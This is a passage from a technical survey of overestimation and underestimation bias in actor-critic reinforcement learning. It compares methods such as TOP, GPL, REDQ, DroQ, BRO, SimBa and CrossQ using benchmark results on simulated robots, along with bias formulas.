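| TD3 | 5386 | 9566 | 3390 | 4412 | 4242 |
| TD3 with distributional critics | 5003 | 11170 | 3392 | 4560 | 5642 |
| TD3 with adjustable pessimism | 5445 | 12477 | 3458 | 4832 | 6096 |
| TD3 with both (TOP) | 5899 | 13144 | 3688 | 5111 | 6336 |

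OAC no longer has an advantage on Humanoid, but it now clearly leads SAC on Ant and Hopper. TD3 beats both on Hopper without directed exploration. These results suggest that optimistic exploration helps moderately on some robots, but they don't show that underexploration is a large problem for pessimistic critics in general.

### Choosing the level with a bandit

Moskovitz and colleagues suspected that the right amount of pessimism depends on the task and the stage of training. They first compared two fixed versions of one algorithm. The pessimistic version takes the average of the two critics and subtracts 0.71 times the distance between them, more than the 0.5 that would give the minimum. The other version uses the plain average, which they call "optimistic" because it tends to be too high. The optimistic version performed better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic one on Hopper. This fits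 the TD3 ablation, where taking the minimum mattered on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah.

TOP switches between two levels of optimism during training with a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among a few options and increasingly favours those that have worked well. Before each episode, the algorithm draws one of the two levels. The critics and the actor both train with that level until the episode ends, so optimism can affect the critics' targets, unlike in OAC. The algorithm then takes the change in return since the previous episode, divides it by the probability of the level it drew, and adds a multiple of the result to that level's weight. A higher weight makes the level more likely to be drawn next time.

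TOP's critics are also distributional, meaning they predict the range of possible returns as well as the average. In the table, adjustable pessimism alone accounts for over 80% of TOP's gain over TD3 on HalfCheetah and Ant, but only about a tenth on Humanoid, where the gain comes from combining it with distributional critics.

TOP only matched the fixed optimistic version on HalfCheetah and the fixed pessimistic version on Hopper. So on these two robots, switching helped by finding the better level of optimism without the designer having to know it in advance. Ant may be different, because the bandit grew more pessimistic there during the first half of training and more optimistic afterwards.

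### Learning the penalty from the critics' errors

A return arrives only once per episode and is noisy, so a bandit can compare only a few levels. Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), which Cetin and Celiktutan (2021) introduced in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts a continuous penalty after every update. Its target is

y = r + γ · (m − βw),

where m is the average of all the critics' estimates and w is the average distance between pairs of critics. (SAC's randomness bonus is left out here.) With two critics, β = 0.5 gives the minimum. The average size of w doesn't depend on the number of critics, so the same β has a similar effect in a larger ensemble.

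To adjust β, GPL compares the targets with the critics' current estimates for actions in the replay buffer. Those actions came from earlier policies, so the current actor didn't select them because their values were overestimated. Cetin and Celiktutan therefore assume that the critics' estimates for these actions are correct on average. Under that assumption, if the targets are higher than the estimates, the excess must come from overestimating the value of the current actor's choices, so GPL raises β. If the targets are lower, it reduces β.

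Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that the assumption is hard to defend in full, because biased targets gradually bias the critics too. If the critics fitted their low targets perfectly, there would be no difference, and β would stop moving even if every estimate were 56σ too low. In their experiments β did move slowly, and it often failed to settle when it started far from its eventual range. Even so, the measured bias stayed much closer to zero than with either of two fixed penalties, whose bias varied between robots, stages of training and repeated runs of the same setup.

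The best level of pessimism also varied widely between robots. In the three best runs on each robot, β ended at an average of 0.34 on Walker2d, 0.53 on Ant and 0.86 on Humanoid. The minimum of two critics corresponds to 0.5, so by this measure it is too pessimistic for Walker2d and not pessimistic enough for Humanoid. When Cetin and Celiktutan fixed β at these values, the agent did nearly as well on Walker2d and Humanoid as the adaptive version, which still did best overall. Most of the benefit on those two robots therefore seems to come from using the right level for the task, as with TOP on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

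On Humanoid, TOP grew more optimistic during training, while GPL settled on a heavy penalty. When Cetin and Celiktutan put a TOP-style bandit into their own algorithm, the bandit also quickly settled on the pessimistic option. Their algorithm trains ten critics with 20 updates per time step, while TOP trains two critics with one update per step. The right amount of pessimism thus appears to depend on the learning algorithm as well as the robot, so reusing one algorithm's setting in another is risky.

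GPL also provides indirect evidence of underexploration. Cetin and Celiktutan replaced the clipped minimum with GPL in DrQv2, an algorithm that controls simulated robots from camera images, and changed nothing else. On a pole swing-up task with sparse rewards, the original DrQv2 averaged 503 over five runs with a standard deviation of 411, which suggests that some runs learned the task and others made little progress. With GPL, the average was 837 and the standard deviation 15. Cetin and Celiktutan think overly pessimistic critics kept DrQv2 from exploring enough, though they didn't measure exploration directly.

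A further variant makes the actor temporarily more optimistic by subtracting from its β an offset that starts at 0.5 and fades to zero. Over 12 image-based tasks, this raised the average score after 3 million frames from 720 to 744, compared with 671 for DrQv2. On the standard robots, where the agent receives joint positions and speeds instead of images, it helped only marginally on two of the three tested and not on the third.

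### Truncation, third critics and second actors

Other methods change how the critics' estimates combine into a target. Truncated quantile critics, which Arsenii Kuznetsov and colleagues introduced in 2020, use distributional critics, which represent the possible returns as a list of quantiles. To compute the target, the method drops a fixed fraction of the quantiles from the high end and averages the rest. The designer can adjust the pessimism in small steps by changing how many quantiles to drop, whereas with a minimum the designer can change only the number of critics. (REDQ, covered in the next section, takes the minimum of two critics sampled from a larger ensemble.) However, a wide range of predicted returns can come from randomness in the task as well as from limited knowledge of it, so truncation can also penalize actions whose value the critics estimate accurately.

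Saglam and colleagues add a third critic and use min(max(Q₁, Q₂), Q₃). With independent errors of equal size, this estimate falls below the true value by 0.28σ on average, exactly half the shortfall of the minimum of two critics. They report that the change made underestimation negligible and improved on TD3 across 12 tasks. The rule has no setting to tune, which also means it can't be adjusted for a task that needs more pessimism.

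A more recent example adds a second actor. In *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each of two actors proposes a next action, and the algorithm checks which proposal gives a target closer to the current estimate. One version of the target is

y = r + γ · [v · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) + (1 − v) · Q₁(s′, b′)],

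where a′ is the proposal with the closer target and b′ is the other one. At v = 1 this is an ordinary clipped target, and lower values mix in an estimate from a single critic, which tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues found that overestimation helped in some environments and underestimation in others. That agrees with what Moskovitz and colleagues had found four years earlier. The new method makes the balance easier to control, but the designer still has to choose v.

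### The rewards behind the tuning

All of these methods need rewards from the task to set their pessimism. Ciosek and colleagues tuned OAC's two bounds and exploration limit by the average return over the first 250,000 steps on four robots. TOP's bandit learns from the return of each episode. For truncated quantile critics and the two-actor method, the designer has to compare returns under different settings.

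GPL is a partial exception because it adjusts β using the differences between targets and estimates, never a return. Those differences still include the observed reward, and Cetin and Celiktutan judged the method by the returns it achieved. They argue that returns can be a poor signal for adjusting pessimism during training. The TOP-style bandit did much worse than GPL on Walker2d and Ant, and they suggest that on these tasks a higher return in the next episode is weak evidence of how well the agent will learn in the long run.

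In a simulator, the return measures the objective, so a designer can run the policy to tell whether the critic is too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough. The designer can't check this way when the agent is trained on a reward proxy, because a return computed from the proxy includes the proxy's errors.

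## REDQ: the lower of two critics drawn from ten

TD3 and SAC normally train their critics once for every step the agent takes. Steps are fast in a simulator but slower on a real robot, where training repeatedly on stored experience helps the agent learn more from each one. The number of critic updates per step is called the update-to-data ratio. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) notes that DQN used a ratio of 0.25, or one update every four steps. *R2R2* (2026) gives 1 as the typical limit for standard algorithms and about 20 as the recent trend.

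Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced randomized ensembled double Q-learning (REDQ) in a paper of the same name. REDQ trains ten critics, updating them 20 times per environment step, and computes each target from the lower of the estimates given by two critics drawn at random.

### Why more updates inflate the estimates

Only new experience can show that the critics overrate an action the agent hasn't tried. With 20 updates per environment step, the inflated estimate enters 20 rounds of targets before the agent takes its next step. The target networks also offer less protection because they follow the critics more closely between steps. If they move 0.5% of the way towards the current critics at each update, they cover almost 10% of the distance per environment step.

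In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case. They collected 1,000 random experiences on a simple simulated task and trained SAC on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before it gathered more. The value estimates started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously, even for actions in the data. Agents that had more of this initial training took longer to start learning afterwards.

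Hussing and colleagues suspected that the growth began with actions missing from the data. The critics overrate such an action, the inflated target causes a large update, and the optimizer's momentum, which carries past updates into later ones, keeps raising the estimates. When they added a penalty that kept the actor close to the recorded actions, the estimates grew far less, though still too much. The problem occurred even though SAC already uses the lower of two critics, so they regard it as a failure of optimization that goes beyond the statistical bias Thrun and Schwartz described. They also saw estimates diverge at unpredictable times in ordinary training on a simulated humanoid at a ratio of 32.

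### One step of the algorithm

REDQ builds on SAC and does the following for each step.

1. The agent takes an action and stores the experience.
2. The algorithm draws 256 stored experiences and picks two of the ten target critics, i and j, at random.
3. For each experience, the actor proposes an action a′ in the next state, and the target is y = r + γ · [min(Q′ᵢ(s′, a′), Q′ⱼ(s′, a′)) − α · log π(a′ | s′)].
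4. All ten critics take a gradient step towards this target, and their target networks move 0.5% of the way towards them.
5. After 20 rounds of steps 2 to 4, the actor takes one step in the direction that raises the average of all ten critics plus the randomness bonus.

REDQ is pessimistic only in its targets. Its actor trains on the average of all ten critics, whereas SAC's trains on the lower of two. If one critic overrates an action by 10, the average rises by only 1. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all ten share, and such errors are likely because the critics train on the same data and targets, as in TD3.

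### What the subset size controls

Let N be the number of critics and M the number drawn for each target, so that REDQ normally has N = 10 and M = 2. Chen and colleagues analysed a version with tables and a finite set of actions, where the target uses the action with the highest minimum over the M critics. They assumed that the critics' errors are independent and average zero, and that all critics have the same error distribution for a given action. Their Theorem 1 describes the expected bias of the target after one update:

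- For a fixed M, it doesn't depend on N.
- At M = 1, it is zero or positive.
- It never rises as M increases.
- If the errors have an upper limit, it becomes negative once M is large enough.

The first result holds because two critics drawn from ten have the same error distribution as two drawn from a thousand. With M = 1, the method is ordinary Q-learning and overestimates as usual. Adding another estimate can lower the minimum but never raise it. As M grows, the minimum for every action approaches the lowest value its estimates can take, which is below the true value.

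The room with ten equally good doors shows how large the bias is. Let each critic's error be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of M errors exceeds x with probability (1 − Φ(x))^M, so the probability that the highest of the ten minima is below x is

F(x) = [1 − (1 − Φ(x))^M]¹⁰.

The expected bias before discounting is ∫ x · F′(x) dx, which requires numerical integration.

*Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) derives an exact formula for the bias when errors are uniform between −τ and τ. With n equally good actions and the minimum taken over M critics, the bias before discounting is τ(1 − 2t), where t is the product of k/(k + 1/M) for k from 1 to n. Setting τ to √3 gives these errors a standard deviation of 1 as well.

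| Critics in the minimum (M) | Bias with Gaussian errors | Bias with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.539 | +1.417 |
| 2 | +0.674 | +0.796 |
| 3 | +0.259 | +0.327 |
| 4 | −0.003 | −0.007 |
| 5 | −0.191 | −0.251 |

In both cases, the bias changes sign just before M = 4. Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so the last part of the theorem doesn't formally cover them, but the bias becomes negative anyway. Discounting multiplies each value by γ, which doesn't change its sign.

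Four is the right value of M only for this room. With two equally good actions, the uniform formula is already negative at M = 2, and with 100 equally good actions it first becomes negative at M = 8. On simulated robots, where an actor proposes the action and the algorithm doesn't compute an exact maximum, two critics were enough to cause slight underestimation.

A designer can therefore increase N to make the average of the critics less noisy without making the targets more pessimistic. This depends on the critics' errors being independent. The theorem leaves out the shared error b from the first section, which adding critics doesn't reduce.

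### Maxmin Q-learning, where M equals N

Maxmin Q-learning, which Lan and colleagues proposed a year before REDQ, takes the minimum over the whole ensemble. It usually updates one randomly chosen critic at a time, using a separate random batch for each update, to keep the critics nearly independent. Because M equals N, each added critic also makes the targets more pessimistic.

Lan and colleagues tested the effect of overestimation on a problem much like the robot's junction. One action ended the run with a reward of 0, and the other led to eight actions with noisy rewards. When the noisy rewards averaged slightly above zero, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, and double Q-learning settled on a worse one. When the average was slightly below zero, double Q-learning was fastest. Overestimation helped when the uncertain branch was worth exploring and slowed learning when it wasn't.

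On seven small benchmark tasks, a neural-network version of Maxmin matched or outperformed the alternatives, with the number of critics, N, chosen between 2 and 9. In the two games with results plotted for several ensemble sizes, larger ensembles learned more slowly at first but reached better final scores.

Chen and colleagues got a different result on Ant. With more than three critics, their variant of Maxmin underestimated so heavily that the errors built up through the targets and made learning unstable. They attribute the difference to continuous actions with many dimensions, since Lan and colleagues had used tasks with a few discrete actions. (SAC-N, covered later, takes the full minimum over much larger ensembles, but it learns from fixed datasets.)

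### Matching a model-based method

Before REDQ, most algorithms that learned well at high ratios used a dynamics model, a learned predictor of the next state and reward. The leading example was model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains on both real experience and synthetic experience from its model. Chen and colleagues ran MBPO and REDQ at a ratio of 20 on four robots, with five runs each, and compared them with SAC at a ratio of 1. The table gives average returns halfway through training and at the end.

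| Robot and number of steps | SAC | MBPO | REDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 62,000 | 594 | 1919 | 3278 |
| Hopper, 125,000 | 2404 | 3131 | 3517 |
| Walker2d, 150,000 | 760 | 3308 | 3544 |
| Walker2d, 300,000 | 2556 | 3537 | 4589 |
| Ant, 150,000 | 1245 | 4388 | 4803 |
| Ant, 300,000 | 2485 | 5774 | 5369 |
| Humanoid, 150,000 | 674 | 1604 | 2641 |
| Humanoid, 300,000 | 1633 | 4199 | 4674 |

REDQ's return, averaged over the robots, was 1.4 times MBPO's halfway through training and 1.1 times at the end. The early lead came mostly from Hopper and Humanoid, and MBPO finished ahead on Ant. REDQ used 26% to 70% as many parameters as MBPO, depending on the robot, and MBPO took about 75% longer to run.

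REDQ needs less real experience than SAC but more computation. To reach a return of 5000 on Ant, SAC needed 771,000 environment steps and REDQ needed 153,000. REDQ updates each of its ten critics 20 times per step, for a total of about 31 million critic updates. SAC updates its two critics once per step, for a total of about 1.5 million.

### The spread of the bias

To find out why REDQ works with so many updates, Chen and colleagues compared it with two other algorithms that also make 20 updates per step. SAC-20 is SAC with that many updates, and AVG is an ensemble whose targets use the average of the critics instead of a minimum. REDQ learned faster than both. On Ant and Humanoid, SAC-20 did poorly and AVG did considerably better than SAC-20.

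"Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning" also compares the critics' estimate for every action each policy took with the discounted reward that followed, and divides the difference by the average return. The mean of these scaled differences shows whether the critics generally overestimate or underestimate. Their standard deviation shows how much the bias varies between states and actions.

Chen and colleagues argue that the standard deviation of the bias matters as much as its mean, since only an uneven bias can change the ranking of actions. Suppose two actions are worth 100 and 98. If the critics underrate the better one by 3 and overrate the other by 3, the average bias is zero, but the agent picks the worse action.

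The measurements fit this argument. Mean bias was slightly closer to zero for AVG than for REDQ on Ant, and for SAC-20 than for REDQ on Humanoid, yet REDQ learned faster on both. REDQ's bias was slightly negative and varied little for most of training, while the biases of AVG and SAC-20 had a larger spread on all four robots.

This is still a correlation across three algorithms. The spread covers only the actions the policy took, so it doesn't directly show whether the critics misranked the other actions in a given state. Each comparison also uses the reward from a single episode, and any randomness in that reward adds to the spread.

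### Varying the ensemble and the subset

Chen and colleagues ran their main ablations on Ant. Increasing N from 2 to 15 while keeping M at 2 generally made the mean bias more stable, reduced its spread and improved returns. Five critics already helped a great deal. These results agree with the theorem's separation of N from M, although the theorem assumes that the critics' errors are independent, and they were not.

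The REDQ experiments also included fractional values of M. At M = 1.5, for example, the target uses one critic half the time and the lower of two the other half. Raising M lowered the mean bias, as predicted, and high values made the estimates so pessimistic that the agent had trouble learning. M = 2 worked best overall.

The random draw seems to matter less. When Chen and colleagues divided the ten critics into five fixed pairs and picked one pair for each update, performance was similar to REDQ's. Another variant averaged the lower estimate over all 45 possible pairs. That average equals the mean of the ten critics minus half the average distance between pairs, which is GPL's target with β fixed at 0.5. This target has the same expected value as REDQ's but less variance. Chen and colleagues proved that, with independent errors, its variance approaches zero as N grows. The variant still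 did worse than REDQ on Ant and Hopper, about the same on Humanoid and slightly better on Walker2d. Chen and colleagues suggest that some randomness in the targets may reduce overfitting early in training or help exploration.

Much of REDQ's advantage comes from its high update-to-data ratio. On Ant, REDQ's returns improved as the ratio rose from 1 to 20, while its bias changed little. SAC improved slightly at ratios of 5 and 10 but became much worse at 20. Also updating the actor 20 times per step always hurt SAC, but it slightly helped REDQ on Walker2d and Ant.

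### DroQ: two critics with dropout

Training ten critics takes a lot of computation. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2021) introduced DroQ, which replaces them with two critics that use dropout and layer normalization. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units each time it computes an output, so a critic's estimate for the same action varies slightly. In REDQ, this variation comes from the random choice of critics. DroQ uses the lower of its two critics' estimates in the target and their average to train the actor, and it keeps REDQ's ratio of 20 updates per environment step.

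DroQ learned about as fast as REDQ on Walker2d and Ant, faster on Hopper and slightly slower on Humanoid. On Hopper, DroQ took 948 milliseconds for one step and the 20 critic updates that go with it, compared with 2,328 for REDQ and 910 for SAC with the same number of updates. DroQ had about a fifth as many parameters as REDQ and used about a third as much memory at its peak.

On Ant and Humanoid, removing either dropout or layer normalization lowered returns and increased the bias. Hiraoka and colleagues found that dropout alone made the critics' training error fluctuate, and that layer normalization steadied it. Dropout also didn't fully replace a second critic, since taking the smaller of two evaluations of one dropout critic gave lower returns than using two separately trained critics.

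DroQ has a simple design, but its settings vary by robot. When Hiraoka and colleagues repeated the experiments in REDQ's original code, they retuned the dropout rate for each robot, using values from 0.0001 on Hopper to 0.1 on Humanoid.

They also tested larger ensembles of dropout critics. On Ant and Humanoid, agents learned faster with five or ten critics than with two. With five or more, layer normalization alone produced most of the improvement over plain critics, and dropout contributed little. They recommend combining dropout and layer normalization in small ensembles and using layer normalization alone in large ones.

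## Layer normalization as a rival to the minimum

DroQ needed layer normalization as well as a second critic, and in large ensembles the normalization provided most of the benefit. A more stable network might therefore make the minimum unnecessary. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* by combining pessimistic targets with general methods for stabilizing neural networks.

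### Sixty-four versions of SAC

The study covered nine methods in three groups:

- Critic regularization changes how the critics' estimates enter the target. The options were clipped double Q-learning, TOP and GPL.
- Network regularization constrains the critic's network. The options were layer normalization, spectral normalization (which limits how much a layer can amplify its input) and weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at every update).
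- Plasticity regularization tries to keep the networks able to learn. The options were periodic resets to fresh random weights, an activation function that also passes on negative signals, and an optimizer that looks for flat regions of the loss.

Each version of SAC used one method or none from each group, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions. All 64 trained on seven DeepMind Control tasks, mostly simulated animals and humanoids that must walk or run, and on seven MetaWorld tasks, where a robot arm handles objects. With two update-to-data ratios (2 and 16) and ten runs per setting, this comes to almost 18,000 runs.

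Nauman and colleagues measured overestimation by comparing the critic's estimates with the average discounted reward over five runs of the policy. Layer normalization and spectral normalization reduced overestimation more than any of the three methods designed to correct value estimates. Resets were also very effective, although their purpose is to preserve plasticity.

The general methods also produced better returns. On both benchmarks, agents usually did better without critic regularization, especially if they already used normalization or resets. TOP was an exception on DeepMind Control. GPL, which had beaten a TOP-style bandit in Cetin and Celiktutan's own algorithm, was the least robust.

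The effect of the minimum depended on the task. It helped on DeepMind Control locomotion overall, though it hurt on Hopper Hop and Quadruped Run, and it clearly lowered returns on MetaWorld. Adding other regularizers made up for the loss on Quadruped Run but not on Hopper Hop.

Layer normalization made the biggest difference on two tasks with a simulated dog, where the policy chooses 38 numbers at every step. Model-free agents given joint positions and speeds had previously made little progress on these tasks. With layer normalization, resets and 16 updates per step, SAC came close to a leading model-based agent over 4 million steps. Once an agent had both layer normalization and resets, it hardly mattered which critic regularization it used, if any.

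### How normalization limits extrapolation

Layer normalization rescales the outputs of a layer's units each time the network processes an input. If the layer has d units with outputs h, it computes

LN(h) = (h − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h),

where the mean and standard deviation are over the d units. (Most versions then apply a learned scale and offset to each unit, left out here.) The squares of the normalized outputs always sum to d, so their length as a vector is √d for any input. If the critic's last layer multiplies them by weights w, then

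|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ · √d,

plus a constant if the last layer has one. An activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, can only shorten the vector, so the limit still holds. It also holds for actions the agent has never tried.

Suppose a layer has three units with outputs 3, 1 and −4 for a familiar action, and the last layer's weights are 2, 1 and −1. Without normalization, the estimate is 11. If an extreme action makes the three outputs ten times as large, the estimate rises to 110, although nothing in the data supports it. With normalization, the outputs become 1.02, 0.34 and −1.36 in both cases and the estimate stays at 3.7. With these weights, no action can raise the estimate above 4.2.

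The actor then finds fewer overrated actions, and the targets pass on less error. This would also explain why normalization matters so much on the dog tasks, where the recorded experience covers only a tiny part of a space with 38 action dimensions. The explanation follows from the formula, but the 64-version comparison didn't test it directly. Nauman and colleagues attribute the benefit on the dog tasks mainly to smoother activations.

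The limit on the critic's estimates has to be high enough to include the true values, so normalization prevents runaway estimates more reliably than it prevents mild overestimation. Training can also raise the limit by increasing the weights. Normalization can't correct errors that come from the data. In the robot's room, four lucky payments behind door seven would still make a normalized critic overestimate that door.

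Unlike the minimum, normalization can reduce the error b that critics share. If two unnormalized networks both extrapolate upwards from the same data, b is large. Normalization limits the extrapolation in each network, whether or not the other makes the same mistake.

The minimum often hurts normalized critics, perhaps because they no longer overestimate much. The minimum's downward bias then has little overestimation to offset and can accumulate through the targets.

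### Exploding values and plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new information. A reinforcement learning agent needs it throughout training because its targets and data keep changing, and a critic that has lost plasticity can no longer fit them.

Exploding values can damage plasticity by making updates very large. With a squared error, the gradient for one experience is 2(Q − y)∇Q, so a target y that differs from Q by 1,000 produces a gradient 1,000 times as large as one that differs by 1. The optimizer rescales its steps, but a sudden jump in the gradient can still move the weights a long way. Some ReLU units may then receive negative input for every state in the data. These units, called dormant, output zero and have zero gradient, so they stop learning. As more units become dormant, the critic has fewer features to tell states apart, which makes the inflated values harder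 to correct.

This account is plausible but unproven. Nauman and colleagues write that the cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, and that no single factor among dormant units, large weights and a loss of distinct features explains it. They measured correlations, and these varied by task. Large gradients correlated with low returns on the dog tasks and on MetaWorld, but not consistently on the other DeepMind Control tasks. Dormant units correlated with low returns on DeepMind Control, but agents with many dormant units did well on Reach, an easy MetaWorld task.

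The resets reduced overestimation as well as dormancy, which suggests that value errors and plasticity affect each other. Hussing and colleagues, who had seen SAC's estimates explode at high update ratios, also changed the network. They scaled the critic's features to unit length, which made learning at high ratios possible without resets.

### BRO and the average of two critics

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) built the algorithm BRO (*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*) on these findings. BRO starts from SAC and gives it a critic with about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size, with layer normalization after every hidden layer. It also uses weight decay, resets, ten updates per step and an optimistic exploration policy similar to OAC's. BRO keeps two critics, but trains them and the actor on the average of the two critics' estimates instead of the minimum.

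In tests of BRO on ten tasks, restoring the minimum was one of the three most damaging changes, along with shrinking the critic and cutting the updates to one per step. It therefore hurt performance more than removing optimistic exploration, which had improved performance by about 10%. Across 40 tasks from DeepMind Control, MetaWorld and MyoSuite (a set of simulated muscle and hand tasks), BRO beat the best model-free and model-based algorithms in the comparison.

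Nauman and colleagues also ran BRO on the dog tasks with three critic networks: BroNet (BRO's own), one with spectral normalization, and a plain one. All values except the final return are averages over training.

| Measure on the dog tasks | BroNet | Spectral normalization | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 763.5 | 73.5 | 167 |
| Value estimate | 58 | 154 | 120,000 |
| Size of the gradient | 35.5 | 88 | 96,100 |
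| Critic's error on its targets | 0.38 | 43,100 | 60,300,000 |

DeepMind Control tasks give a reward of at most 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 no correct value can exceed 100, ignoring SAC's entropy bonus. BroNet's average value estimate was within this limit, while the plain network's was more than a thousand times too high. Keeping estimates small is not enough to get good returns, however. The network with spectral normalization overestimated far less than the plain one but got even lower returns, because its critic still fit its targets poorly.

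Once the plain critics' estimates have exploded, taking their minimum could do little to correct them, and repairing the network helps far more. The minimum of two estimates is their average minus half the difference between them, so the critics would have to differ by almost 240,000 to bring an average of 120,000 down to 100. One of them would then already have to be about right. A minimum applied from the start might have slowed the growth, but in Hussing and colleagues' experiments SAC's estimates exploded despite it.

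BRO's results depend on more than its network. When Nauman and colleagues put the same kinds of critic into ordinary SAC, which uses the minimum, the best version reached about 25% of the maximum score, while BRO reached over 90%. Removing the minimum accounts for some of that gap, but BRO also added resets, weight decay and optimistic exploration.

### CrossQ and SimBa

CrossQ normalizes each feature across a batch of experiences instead of across the units of a layer. This is harder in reinforcement learning because the critic learns from the stored actions of earlier policies, while its targets depend on actions from the current policy. An early version, *CrossQ* (2019), found that standard batch and layer normalization helped little and often made results much worse.

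*Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (2025), which applies such algorithms to tracing nerve fibres in brain scans, explains that CrossQ's remedy is to remove the target network and pass the stored actions and the next actions through the critic as one combined batch. Both are then normalized with the same mean and standard deviation.

The later version of CrossQ makes one update per environment step, compared with 20 for REDQ and DroQ, yet reportedly outperforms both (*Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training*, 2026). This supports improving the network over adding critics or updates, but the advantage depends on the tasks. Nauman and colleagues found that CrossQ's strong results on the standard robots didn't carry over to their 40 tasks. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) found CrossQ hard to tune on DeepMind Control and stabilized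 it by normalizing the weights. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) reports that, with this change and five updates per step, CrossQ was competitive with BRO at ten updates.

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) changes only SAC's network. The new network standardizes the observations, adds shortcuts that carry signals past each block of layers, and applies layer normalization inside the blocks and again just before the output. Because of that last normalization, the limit ‖w‖ · √d applies directly to the critic. On seven hard dog and humanoid tasks, the shortcuts alone raised the average return by 50 points, layer normalization alone by 150, and all the components together by 550. SAC got worse as its plain network grew, but with SimBa it kept improving up to 17 million parameters.

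Layer normalization doesn't stop the weights from growing, so a given learning rate can have very different effects as training goes on. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimbaV2, which addresses this by scaling both the features and the weights to unit length. It also uses a distributional critic and rescales the rewards. Over 57 tasks, SimbaV2 averaged a normalized score of 0.848 with one update per step, compared with 0.818 for the version of SimBa that used the most compute and 0.807 for BRO.

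SimBa's component tests varied the network but kept the same rule for combining critics. They show that a better network can greatly improve SAC, but not whether taking the minimum still helps with that network.

### Why FastTD3 kept the minimum and its successor dropped it

FastTD3 generally did better with the minimum than with the average, which seemed to contradict BRO. Its networks had no layer normalization, which had slowed training in tests without much benefit. Seo and colleagues suggested that thousands of parallel simulations and very large batches already gave the critic varied, recent data. FastTD3 also makes only 2 to 8 updates for every 128 to 4,096 parallel environment steps, so its critics have less opportunity to overfit.

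Seven months later, an overlapping team (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about both choices. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, they trained full-body humanoid controllers with FastTD3 and FastSAC, the corresponding version of SAC. They found that layer normalization made training more stable and that the average of the two critics worked better than the minimum for both algorithms. They illustrate this with FastSAC on a Unitree G1 robot walking over rough terrain.

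The two results are compatible if the best target depends on the network: plain critics need the minimum to restrain their errors, while for normalized critics the minimum's bias outweighs this benefit. BRO's dog experiment fits this explanation, since its plain critics trained on an average and exploded.

It is less clear why layer normalization became useful between the two papers. Seo and colleagues say that it helps on high-dimensional tasks, and they trained robots using all their joints, with random pushes and changes in friction and mass. But they had also retuned the exploration noise and cut the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.001. Layer normalization may have helped because the lower weight decay did less to keep the critic's estimates under control.

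### Tasks where normalization falls short

Layer normalization, like the minimum, does not work well on every benchmark. Nauman and colleagues found that both did badly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalization worked best. Gradients there were orders of magnitude larger than on DeepMind Control at 16 updates per step, which may be why spectral normalization's direct limit on amplification helped. BRO still succeeded on MetaWorld with layer normalization, so a larger network, weight decay and resets can apparently make up for layer normalization's weakness there.

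The results didn't hold consistently for camera images either. In a small test with three runs per task and one update per step, Nauman and colleagues added layer normalization to DrQ, an image-based agent. Its return rose from 75 to 116 on Hopper Hop but fell from 173 to 88 on Acrobot Swingup and from 727 to 680 on Cheetah Run.

A stable critic can still produce a poor policy. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) trained SAC on Walker2d at a high update ratio, using a monitor to flag runs whose value estimates were growing dangerously. Each of 32 random seeds ran once with a plain critic and once with layer normalization. The monitor flagged 17 of the plain runs and none of the normalized ones, which also had almost no dormant units. But in the 15 pairs without a flag, the normalized runs ended with about a third of the plain runs' return. Training lasted only 80,000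 steps, so normalization may have slowed learning rather than limited the final result.

*Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) found that layer normalization was critical to its own algorithm, especially on complex humanoid tasks.

*Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps the minimum, training an agent on recorded data before it begins to act and scoring candidate actions by the lower of two critics' estimates. The case for pessimism is stronger in this offline phase than in the online experiments that favoured the average, because no new experience corrects the critics.

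## SAC-N and EDAC: large critic ensembles on fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and can't try its own actions during training. This suits tasks such as driving and medical treatment, where trial and error could do serious harm.

### Errors that no experience corrects

Suppose the robot from the first section learns from a log in which earlier robots opened only nine of the ten doors. Its critic is a neural network, so it extrapolates a value for the tenth door from the other nine. If that value is 3, the target for turning right becomes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the estimate for walking down the corridor moves towards 2.43. An online robot would soon open the door and correct the estimate, but the offline robot keeps training on the same log.

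Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to training the critic on actions from the dataset while computing its targets with actions from the current policy. Since the policy is trained to maximize the critic's estimate, it drifts towards out-of-distribution actions whose values the critic overestimates. The states in the targets come from the dataset, so during training only the actions are out of distribution. After training, the policy's actions can also lead it into out-of-distribution states.

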